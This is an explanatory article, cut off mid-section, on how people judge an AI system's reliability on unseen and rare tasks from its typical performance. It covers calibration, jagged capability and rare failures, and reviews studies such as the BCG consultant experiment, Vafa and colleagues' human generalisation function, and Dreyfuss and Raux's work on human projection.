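# How people judge an AI system's reliability in unseen and rare cases from its typical performance

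## Average performance, local reliability and rare failures

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system rarely know how well it will do on the task at hand. They infer this from how it did on earlier tasks or from a score they have read, such as the share of exam questions it answered correctly. They then use that inference to decide whether to hand over a task, whether to check the result, and whether to give up on the system after a mistake. The older research on these judgments comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and began with autopilots and plant controllers. The newer research consists largely of experiments with large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

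### Two systems with the same score

Average performance is the share of tasks a system gets right over a whole test set or period of use. Local reliability is the probability that it succeeds on one particular task or narrow kind of task. The average is a weighted mean of the local figures. If tasks of kind *i* make up a share *w*ᵢ of the test, and the system succeeds on them with probability *r*ᵢ, its average performance is the sum of the products *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ. Very different sets of local figures can give the same average, and the weights reflect the mix of tasks in the test, which may differ greatly from the mix in a given user's work.

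Suppose two systems read invoices and enter the totals in a ledger, and both get 95% right on the same test. One, the even system, fails at random on 5% of invoices of every kind. The other, the patchy system, gets every domestic invoice right and every foreign-currency invoice wrong, and 5% of the test invoices are in foreign currency. A clerk who handles only foreign-currency invoices will get about 95 correct entries in a hundred from the even system and none from the patchy one. A clerk who handles only domestic invoices will get about 95 from the even system and 100 from the patchy one. If a share *s* of someone's invoices is in foreign currency, the patchy system gets a share 1 − *s* of them right, which matches its test score only when *s* is 5%.

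The two systems also need different remedies. Anyone can recognise a foreign-currency invoice, so the office can send those to a person and let the patchy system handle the rest without error. Sorting doesn't help with the even system, because its mistakes could be on any invoice. Running it several times does help if its errors are independent from run to run. With three runs, two or more will be wrong on only about 0.7% of invoices. Repeated runs don't help an import clerk using the patchy system, because it gets foreign-currency invoices wrong every time.

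Worst-case performance is how a system does on the hardest inputs, or in the worst of repeated runs, within a stated set. The choice of set can change which system does better. Across kinds of invoice, the even system's worst-case accuracy is 95% and the patchy system's is zero. But if each system processes the same domestic invoice ten times, the even system has about a 40% chance of getting it wrong at least once, while the patchy system never does. None of these figures measures how much harm a failure causes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which borrows its categories from safety-critical engineering, treats severity as a separate dimension of reliability, alongside consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions and the predictability of failure.

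### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trusting a system is different from relying on it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, a review that later work on AI still takes as its starting point, defined trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to the consequences. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system's output. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

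People can rely on automation too much or too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Lee and See use the older terms misuse and disuse for these failures. Researchers who study AI advice usually call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance.

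Calibration is the agreement between stated or believed probabilities of success and actual success rates. It can hold over a whole test even when the beliefs about individual cases are wrong. A clerk who gives every invoice a 95% chance of a correct entry is perfectly calibrated over the whole test for both systems, since 95% of the entries are correct. But with the patchy system, that belief is wrong for every invoice, because the true chance is always either 100% or zero. The clerk lacks what Lee and See call resolution, the precision with which a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. They use the term functional specificity for the degree to which trust distinguishes between a system's different functions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) includes elements of both in calibration itself, which it defines as whether judgements and reliance track capability in the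 conditions users actually meet.

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. This count can mislead. Someone who accepts every prediction from a 95% accurate system will be right 95% of the time, but Raees and Papangelis argue that this person is merely complying and has not told good advice from bad.

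### Why most users never see a rare failure

Failures at a rate of 5% show up quickly if the tasks are varied. A clerk who processes 60 invoices drawn at random from the test has about a 95% chance of encountering at least one error with either system. A rare failure is one so infrequent that a typical user or test is unlikely to encounter it. The typical user then has a clean record, which is a run of observed uses or tests without a failure.

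The probability of a clean record follows from one assumption. If each use fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*, and if the uses are independent, the probability that all *n* of them succeed is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, the probability that a user sees no failure in 200 uses is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Across 10,000 such users, the system makes about 2,000 errors in two million uses, yet more than 8,000 of them could truthfully report that it has never failed for them. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the share with a clean record is 98%. Most users of either system therefore see no failures, although one system fails ten times as often as the other. A clean record puts an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound is loose when the number of uses, *n*, is small.

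Assuming that failures are independent also overstates how much users can learn from their own experience. People tend to bring a system the same kinds of task repeatedly, so if failures cluster by kind of task, they also cluster by user. In an extreme case, everyone uses the system equally often, and the overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 comes entirely from one user in a thousand whose every task fails. The other 99.9% of users have a clean record after 200 uses and still have one after 20,000. They are right to expect success on their next familiar task, but their experience would not help the person for whom the system always fails.

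### Jaggedness

Local reliability is jagged when it differs greatly between tasks that look alike to people, which makes weak spots harder to foresee than the patchy invoice reader's. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" to describe how the best LLMs could solve complex mathematical problems but still struggle with very simple ones. He gave the example of a model that had just wrongly answered whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, records that Ethan Mollick replied three minutes later that he and his co-authors had written of a "jagged frontier" the year before. Karpathy conceded that he might have come across it.

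Mollick was referring to an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2023), which first circulated as a working paper. The experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, so the results describe a model that is now outdated. The researchers divided the consultants between two kinds of work and, within each, randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it.

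In one arm, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to a press release. Pretests had confirmed that GPT-4 was good at this kind of work. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and received average marks of 5.7 to 5.9 on a ten-point scale from human graders, compared with 4.4 for those without it.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands could grow most. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer, and the researchers had adjusted the case until GPT-4 would get it wrong without close guidance. Consultants without AI found the right answer 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. On average, the two AI groups scored 19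 percentage points lower. Graders who did not know the correct answer still rated the AI users' recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, so these qualities did not show whether GPT-4 was reliable on this task.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could help with one task but not another, even though both were designed to be similarly complex and familiar to the consultants doing them. It doesn't measure how often such misleading tasks come up in a consultant's week, because the researchers deliberately built a single one. It also doesn't show that success on one task led consultants to rely on GPT-4 for another, because each consultant worked in only one arm of the experiment. Those given the brand case had not just seen GPT-4 excel at the shoe task.

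Karpathy, quoted in Metz (2026), *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, explains that jaggedness surprises people because many kinds of human knowledge and problem-solving ability are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Melanie Mitchell (2026), a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, similarly writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay for The Yale Review, that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. Mitchell attributes part of the difference to how each learns. An LLM learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then receives further training on material such as conversation and code, whereas a person learns by acting in the world and seeking out information.

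Mitchell points out that a bar exam predicts something about human candidates because of unstated assumptions, such as that they have not memorised large portions of the internet. A person who passes has probably acquired an ability that also works on reworded questions, but a machine may have reached the same score in a different way. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, a strong sign that the earlier problems were in its training data. A 2018 neural network classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, in part because rulers appeared more often beside malignant lesions and it had learned to use them as a clue. Both systems did score well, but the way they did so did not carry over to new cases as a human skill would. Mitchell adds that accuracy alone is no evidence of whether a system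 can handle simple variations on the questions it got right.

The essay argues from cases, several of them involving old models, and does not measure how much better one skill predicts another in humans than in AI systems. Metz reports that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have disappeared, which is a reason not to judge a current system by famous past blunders. But this does not show users where the current gaps are, and users who had learned the old gaps must start again with the new model.

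### Two inferences and four views

People make two different inferences from an AI system's typical performance. The first is from seen tasks to unseen ones, such as assuming that a system that wrote a good press release will also analyse the brand data well. The second is from common cases to rare ones, such as assuming that a system that has read 200 invoices correctly will not misread the one that matters. The two inferences call for different evidence. A single trial in foreign currency would have exposed the patchy invoice reader, because it had trouble with a kind of task that nobody had tried. But if a system fails once in 1,000 times on the very task being tested, 200 trials will most likely show no failures. The first inference is weakened by jaggedness, meaning uneven ability across tasks, while the second is limited by the number of trials. Both problems can arise in a single case,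 as when a rare event is also a kind of task the system has never handled.

Researchers have offered four views of how people misjudge an AI system's reliability. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, take the view that people generalize too far from an AI's successes. People do this through a "human generalization function", the rule by which someone who has seen one answer revises their belief that the system will get another question right. Others trace the error to human projection, the assumption that whatever is hard or similar for people is hard or similar for an AI. A third group is concerned that people who see a system fail lower their trust in it more than its record warrants. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, formalizes the fourth view, that even a user who reasons correctly can choose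 badly because the available average score does not show where the system fails.

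## The view that people extend an AI's successes too far

Nobody can try a general-purpose system on every task before using it, so people try a few tasks and extrapolate, much as they do with one another. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* (2024), a news article about the work of Vafa and colleagues, gives the example of expecting a friend who is finicky about other people's grammar to be good at constructing sentences. In the article, Rambachan argues that people generalise about LLMs in the same way, but that these generalisations fail because LLMs lack human patterns of expertise. This causes harm when people give a system tasks they have never seen it do and it does some of them badly.

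### Performance on the tasks people hand over

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed list of questions. Vafa and colleagues propose averaging instead over the questions that people choose to give the system. Let *t*(*x*, *f*) be 1 if system *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it does not, and let *h*(*x* | *f*) be the share of question *x* among all the questions people give to *f*. The system's performance under human deployment is then

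Σₓ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*).

These shares depend on the system, unlike the weights in a benchmark score, because people look at what a system can do before deciding what to give it. A new model may answer more questions correctly and still get a lower figure if people also start giving it questions it cannot answer.

The human generalisation function shapes these shares. Vafa and colleagues write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), a person's belief that system *f* will answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to *x*′. In a simple version, people delegate every question for which this belief exceeds some threshold. Delegation does seem to follow belief. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who believed more strongly that an AI would be right were substantially more likely to hand it the decision. The link was weaker in a visual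 task where people delegated often anyway.

Vafa and colleagues illustrate the danger with two imaginary systems that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The narrow system can do nothing else. The broad system also answers every question on multivariable calculus correctly but fails on single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. People who try the narrow system soon find its limits and use it only for arithmetic, while those who try the broad system may conclude that it is good at mathematics and give it all three kinds of question. With 100 questions of each kind, the narrow system gets all 100 of its questions right, and the broad system gets 200 out of 300. A third of the broad system's answers are wrong, even though it does at least as well as the narrow system on every question, because people also use it for questions it can't answer.

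They also prove that this can happen with almost any pair of systems. Suppose the better system correctly answers every question that the weaker one does but still gets at least one wrong, and the weaker one gets at least one right. If people give the better system only a question it fails and the weaker one only a question it can answer, the weaker one scores 100% and the better one scores zero. The proof shows only that some pattern of delegation reverses the order, and whether people delegate in anything like that pattern is an empirical question.

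The share of correct answers also does not measure how much work gets done. The user of the broad system has 100 more correct answers than the user of the narrow one, but also has 100 wrong ones. If a wrong answer does exactly as much harm as a correct one does good, the two users are equally well off. The broad system is the worse choice only when a wrong answer does more harm than that, so the argument is mainly about high stakes.

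*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions that have no correct answer, such as how much risk to take with one's savings. In its model, people expect the AI's choices to be closer to human choices than they are, so they underestimate how much they will lose by delegating. Suppose a user who decides without studying the problem loses 1 unit on average, and expects the loss from delegating to be only a quarter of its true size. If the true loss is 5 units, the user expects to lose 1.25, so they decide alone and lose 1. If the developer then improves the AI so that the true loss is 3 units, the user expects to lose 0.75, so they delegate and lose 3, which leaves them worse off than before the AI improved.

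### How one answer changes beliefs about another

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues surveyed people through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Respondents first estimated how likely an LLM was to answer one question correctly. They then saw its response to another question and could revise their estimate. The survey never named the LLM. The 16,347 questions came from 79 tasks. Of these, 57 were from MMLU, a benchmark of factual questions on subjects such as law, chemistry and literature, and 22 were from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks its designers chose because they were difficult for LLMs.

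For most pairs of questions drawn at random, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other. Watching an LLM answer a question about a television sitcom, for example, should not change most people's expectations of its basic arithmetic. People who over-extend an AI's successes therefore become more optimistic about questions that seem related to the one it answered, rather than about everything it does. They may be wrong about which questions are related.

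A random sample would have contained few changes in belief, so the researchers collected the data in seven stages. After each stage they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and they included more such pairs in the next stage. This produced 18,480 examples. For a final test, at least eight people judged each of another 492 pairs, and the researchers used the majority response. These pairs brought the total to 18,972. Beliefs changed in 43% of the test pairs, a figure that reflects the researchers' search for such pairs.

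On the test pairs, BERT predicted belief changes with an AUC of 0.81. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen pair that changed beliefs gets a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen pair that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. A prediction based only on whether the earlier answer was correct had an AUC of 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised it to 0.69. BERT did better because it also had the wording of the questions. GPT-4, given ten examples, reached only 0.64. People's generalisations are therefore regular enough for a small model to learn, which partly justifies describing them as a function. But this result doesn't show whether the belief changes are mistaken.

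The researchers then had BERT predict how people would respond to 10,000 random pairs. The average predicted probability that someone would change their belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a correct one. Both figures may be too high for ordinary use, because BERT was trained on data with many belief changes, but the survey responses showed the same asymmetry. People could still extend an AI's successes too far even if they revise their beliefs more often after failures, because how often people revise a belief is a poor guide to whether it is accurate. Someone who expects too much from the start and rarely changes their mind will still be overconfident.

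On some questions, only a wrong answer seems to change what people expect of an AI system. BERT predicts that a correct answer to a basic question about colour hardly affects what people expect on a complex chemistry question, whereas a wrong answer makes them doubt the system. Projecting human patterns of ability onto the system would explain this, since a person who fails at something easy usually fails at something hard.

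The study's clearest examples of people extending a success too far involve Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023. It correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. Respondents who saw this became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded problem, but it got that problem wrong. In another case, it calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't indicate how common it is.

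### Scoring LLMs against people's expectations

For an overall measure, Vafa and colleagues compared people's estimated beliefs with the actual answers of eight LLMs. If *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *b* is the belief that the answer will be correct, each question contributes

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

A correct answer adds the person's confidence in it, *b*. A wrong answer adds the person's doubt, 1 − *b*, multiplied by the weight α. The researchers divide the total by the highest total possible, so the score runs from zero to one. If a wrong answer does α times as much harm as a correct one does good, a person should use the system only if its chance of success is at least α/(1 + α). A weight of 1 therefore corresponds to a deployment threshold of 50%, and a weight of 99 to 99%.

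The scores of four of the eight models were as follows.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 has the highest score of the eight models at thresholds of 50% and 90% but the lowest at 99%. Alpaca, a small model from 2023, goes from last to first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely when mistakes have serious consequences.

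Suppose a system answers 90% of questions correctly, and people always believe that it has a 70% chance of being right. With a weight of 1 on wrong answers, the score is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.66. With a weight of 99, the correct answers still contribute 0.63, but the wrong ones contribute 99 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 2.97. The total of 3.6, divided by a maximum of 10.8, gives 0.33. The score has halved although neither the system nor anybody's beliefs have changed. The 10% of questions that the system gets wrong account for 9.9 of the maximum of 10.8, so the score at 99% almost entirely measures how doubtful people are about those questions.

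GPT-4's last place therefore means that people were more confident, on average, of a correct answer on the questions it got wrong than on the questions the other models got wrong. The difference is small. A score of about 0.38 implies that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers roughly a 62% chance of being correct, and the figure for Alpaca would be only a point or two lower. GPT-4 is 0.002 behind Llama-2 70B. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the researchers give no margins of error. For example, if GPT-4 got 30% of the questions wrong, its score at the 99% threshold would depend almost entirely on about 150 of those pairs.

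A better system also tends to do worse in this column simply because it answers more of the example questions correctly. People see more successes, so they become more confident about related questions in general, including those the system will get wrong. This would happen even if its errors were scattered at random. The ranking alone can't show whether GPT-4 fails where people least expect it to, or whether people just have more confidence in a system they see succeed more often, as they should.

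A low score also does not mean that anyone would use the system too much. In the worked case, people who require a 99% chance of success would not use a system they believed to be right 70% of the time, so its mistakes would do them no harm. If they correctly believed that it was right 90% of the time, they would still not use it, but the score would fall to 0.17. If they wrongly believed that it always failed, they would make the same decision, but the score would be 0.92. The score counts every sampled pair equally, whether or not anyone would give the system the question, so it is not the performance under human deployment that the paper set out to measure.

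Vafa and colleagues checked the result with cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. By that measure, GPT-4 is still the best of the eight models at a threshold of 95% and becomes the worst only at 99%. GPT-4 ranks last at the extreme under both measures, but the threshold at which it loses its lead depends on the measure.

### What people actually said

The beliefs behind these scores are estimates, because nobody in the survey gave an opinion of GPT-4 or Alpaca by name. The researchers used BERT to predict whether a person would revise a belief. Where it predicted a change, they adjusted the belief towards the average that respondents had reported after correct or wrong answers. Where it predicted no change, they kept the initial belief, so the scores partly reflect what people expected of LLMs before seeing any answer. Real users usually know which product they are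 using and have seen many answers from it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that they studied people in the aggregate and after a single example, and that how people generalise may change over time.

A smaller experiment in the same paper does not use BERT, and it is better evidence for the main claim than the scores are. Respondents judged answers to high-school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles. They knew that each example came from either a human or an AI system, but not which. The researchers compared these judgments with the LLMs' answers and with 300 answers from 15 people. When respondents were at least 70% confident, the humans were correct more often than the LLMs. The more confident respondents were about a human, the more often that human was right, but the relationship was much less clear for LLMs. People therefore generalised better about other people than about LLMs.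 However, the experiment covered two kinds of task and 585 pairs of questions, and a different group of 15 people might have been easier or harder to predict.

All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026. The result may now be stronger or weaker. Newer models answer many of the old questions correctly, so people have fewer chances to be overconfident about those questions, but users now also give the models much harder work. Rambachan suggested that people might become better judges by using LLMs more, though that depends on how beliefs carry over between tasks. Specialists may be prone to the same error. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), on using LLMs in place of survey participants, warns researchers that an LLM that matches human responses on one task may not do so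 on related ones.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can also give too little weight to an AI's successes. The researchers showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, and controlled the results so that it failed one, three or five times. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Under the auction's rules, people who cared only about their expected winnings would do best to bid 50 cents times the chance of success they expected.

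Participants who had seen nine successes out of ten bid 27 cents on average, although a 90% chance of success would have been worth 45 cents. Those who had seen five successes bid 21 cents for a chance worth 25. The better record was worth 20 cents more, but people bid only 6 cents more for it. Bids are an imperfect measure of belief, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted that they could, and some may have disliked the risk of losing money. Still, with money at stake and tasks very similar to those they had just watched, people did not extend the tool's successes too far.

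### What people think LLMs know

People may misjudge the answer in front of them, as well as what it implies about the next question. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an LLM's answer and explanation and estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, a Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

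The researchers compared these estimates with what they call model confidence. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability that the LLM assigns to the option it selects. For a trivia question, they asked the LLM whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users do not normally see these probabilities and have to judge from the text alone.

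The models' confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones far better than the participants' estimates did. Its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about three times in four. The participants' estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also describe a calibration gap, in which people's estimates were further from the actual success rates than the models' confidence was. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident. For GPT-3.5, participants' average calibration error was about 29 percentage points, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject.

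The amount of overconfidence depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions so that high and low model confidence were about equally represented, and the LLMs were right on only 50% to 63% of them. Someone who knew how well GPT-3.5 did on MMLU as a whole might well have overestimated it here. Poor discrimination is harder to explain this way, because discrimination is whether people were more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, whatever the overall success rate. Participants could not make up for poor discrimination with their own knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right 39% of the time on the same questions.

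In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the LLMs write long explanations, short ones, or just a sentence giving the answer and how sure the LLM was of it. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were most confident after reading a long explanation and least confident when there was none. But long explanations didn't make them better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the single sentence. The researchers suggest that people read superficially and take length as a sign of accuracy. They also suspect that training on human preferences encourages LLMs to write long explanations, since people tend to prefer detailed answers.

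People also had less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the researchers kept only the responses in which this wording matched the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed, although participants' own answers did not become more accurate. This approach requires a reliable measure of the model's confidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that more recent LLMs were overconfident when predicting which tasks they could solve, and that models that did better on the tasks were not generally better at predicting which ones they would solve.

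*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a newer experiment that gives a more mixed picture of explanations. It tested DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Participants judged eight answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and most participants would have found them too difficult to check. Each group had 25 people. One group saw only the question and the answer, another also saw the reasoning trace, and a third saw an explanation that a second model had written afterwards to support the answer.

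In the study by Palod and colleagues, traces and explanations mainly increased people's acceptance of correct answers. People who saw the trace accepted 76% of the correct answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer, but both groups accepted slightly over half of the wrong ones. With the explanation written afterwards, acceptance rose to 75% for correct answers and from about 54% to 57% for wrong ones. Each group judged wrong answers only about 100 times, so that last increase amounts to three or four judgments. These results support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that traces and explanations lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct.

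Even so, all three groups overestimated the system. They judged 57% of its answers correct when they saw only the answer, 65% with the trace and 66% with the explanation, but only 50% were correct. Users who can't check an AI's answers will tend to count some failures as successes, so they will overestimate the system even if they generalise perfectly from what they have counted.

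## The view that people judge AI by what humans find hard

Someone who can tell which of an AI's answers are right must still judge what each success or failure implies about its other work. With people, the difficulty of the task is a good guide. A bookkeeper who gets a simple addition wrong will probably struggle with a balance sheet, and one who can prepare a balance sheet can almost certainly add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI, which they call human projection. If the AI's performance has little to do with what humans find hard, users will expect too much of it on tasks that are easy for people and too little on tasks that are hard for people, and the same user can rely on it too much or too little depending on the task.

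### One ability and one scale of difficulty

The account starts from what Dreyfuss and Raux call the ability model. People assume that, within a subject such as mathematics, a solver has a single level of ability, each problem has a single level of difficulty, and the chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Under these assumptions, solving a hard problem is stronger evidence of high ability than solving an easy one, and failing an easy problem is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Examiners make similar assumptions when they use item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardised tests, to estimate pupils' proficiency.

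The error comes from the scale of difficulty that people use. They know how hard a task is for humans, δᴴ, but not how hard it is for the AI, δᴬ. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people act as if its difficulty for the AI were

λδᴴ + (1 − λ)δᴬ,

where λ, the degree of projection, runs from zero to one. At zero, people judge the AI's difficulties correctly. At one, they simply substitute human difficulty. The formula describes someone who starts from human difficulty and adjusts it using a vague impression of what the AI finds hard. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ will be.

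Suppose a pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak. Strong pupils solve 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak pupils solve 80% and 10%. If the pupil fails an easy problem, the chance that they are strong falls from 50% to 9%, because weak pupils fail easy problems ten times as often as strong ones. If they fail a hard problem, it falls only to 31%, because strong pupils often fail those too.

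Now suppose an AI system is equally likely to be good, solving 90% of problems, or poor, solving 50%. Suppose also that neither kind of system does any better on problems people find easy. A failure then lowers the chance that the system is good from 50% to 17%, whether people find the failed problem easy or hard.

| Result on one problem | Chance that the pupil is strong | Chance that the AI is good |
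|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 9% | 17% |
| Fails a hard problem | 31% | 17% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% | 64% |
| Solves a hard problem | 86% | 64% |

A teacher who judged the AI by the figures for pupils would underrate it after an easy problem and overrate it after a hard one, whether or not it solved the problem.

The ability model may also explain why, when Vafa and colleagues measured the human generalisation function, most answers changed nobody's beliefs about unrelated questions. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in mathematics as closely tied to ability in physics but not in literature, so a success in mathematics raises their expectations only in related subjects.

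### Beliefs about ChatGPT's mathematics

To test the idea, Dreyfuss and Raux took 414 multiple-choice problems from the Trends in International Mathematics and Science Study, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty as the percentage of adults on Prolific who got it wrong. People answered 67% of the problems correctly on average, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. ChatGPT failed roughly one problem in five regardless of how hard people found the problems, a pattern that none of the human test-takers showed. Human difficulty explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results. However, the researchers gave ChatGPT each problem only once, so they could have missed a weak relationship.

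In December 2023, 222 participants estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had solved each of ten problems, and another 911 made the same estimates for ChatGPT. Neither group knew about the other, and the instructions did not mention how hard the problems were for people. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates. For each percentage point harder a problem was for people, the estimates fell by about 0.66 points for people and 0.32 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest.

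Their average estimate of ChatGPT's score was 80%, close to the actual 82%, but they misjudged how reliable it was in particular cases.

Much of the difference in slope between ChatGPT and other people may come from a belief that ChatGPT is better at mathematics, rather than from doubts about whether human difficulty applies to it. A very able solver loses less ground on harder problems. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people. Their estimates for other people fell by 0.35 points for each point of difficulty, almost the same as the 0.32 for ChatGPT. Participants' estimates may also have followed difficulty more closely because they tried each problem themselves first. Someone who hands over a task without attempting it may think less about how hard it is.

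Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, learned how it had done on another problem, drawn from either the easiest or the hardest in the set, and estimated again. The results imply that estimates rose by about 13 percentage points more when ChatGPT had solved a hard problem than when it had solved an easy one. They fell by only about 5 points more when it had failed an easy problem than when it had failed a hard one. Both differences were in the predicted direction. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also have been comparing the problems directly. The problem they were estimating was hard, so another hard problem would have seemed more relevant than an easy one.

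Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection a bias. Users rarely know what an AI learned from, and their knowledge of people gives them a starting point. Learning about the AI one task at a time would avoid the error but could take much longer. Whether projection helps depends on how closely the AI's performance follows human difficulty, which may vary between systems and subjects. The researchers say their results for an older model are not a general claim about AI. If a system did fail more often on problems that people find hard, beliefs based on human difficulty could be roughly correct.

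### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who judges how hard a task is for AI entirely by how hard it is for humans may never correct a wrong first impression of an AI system, however many results they see.

Suppose a manager can give easy and hard problems to either people or an AI. People solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both. The manager should give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But a manager who tries this will see the AI do far better than people on hard problems and conclude that it has more ability. The manager will then expect it to be better at easy problems too, and give it those as well.

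A manager who starts by giving the AI only easy problems makes the opposite mistake. The AI does worse than people on these problems, so the manager concludes that it is less able and stops using it. A manager who never uses the AI gets no evidence about it and can go on doubting it indefinitely. The only stable outcomes are to use the AI for everything or for nothing. In the model, an outcome is stable if the manager's choice is best given their belief, and that belief best explains the results of the choice. Economists call this a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

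Using the AI for everything can be stable even when the results don't match the manager's beliefs. The manager looks for the single level of ability that best explains a 66% success rate on both easy and hard problems. In the Rasch model, the simplest version of item response theory, the best fit is an AI that solves about 90% of easy problems and 42% of hard ones. Such an AI would beat people at both, so the manager keeps giving it all the work. The manager must then keep believing that the AI solves about 90% of easy problems while seeing it solve 66%. The theorem holds the degree of projection fixed, so it doesn't allow the manager to notice the mismatch and drop the assumption.

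According to the theory, people who project also start using an improving AI later than they should, because they wait until it seems better than humans overall, even if it already beats humans at some tasks. Once they adopt it, they use it for tasks that humans still do better.

### Human-like and plain presentations

In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with the same success rates as in the manager's case. Participants made 60 choices, 30 for each kind of problem. Each time, they gave the problem to a random person or the AI, then learned whether their choice had solved it. At the end, they decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind.

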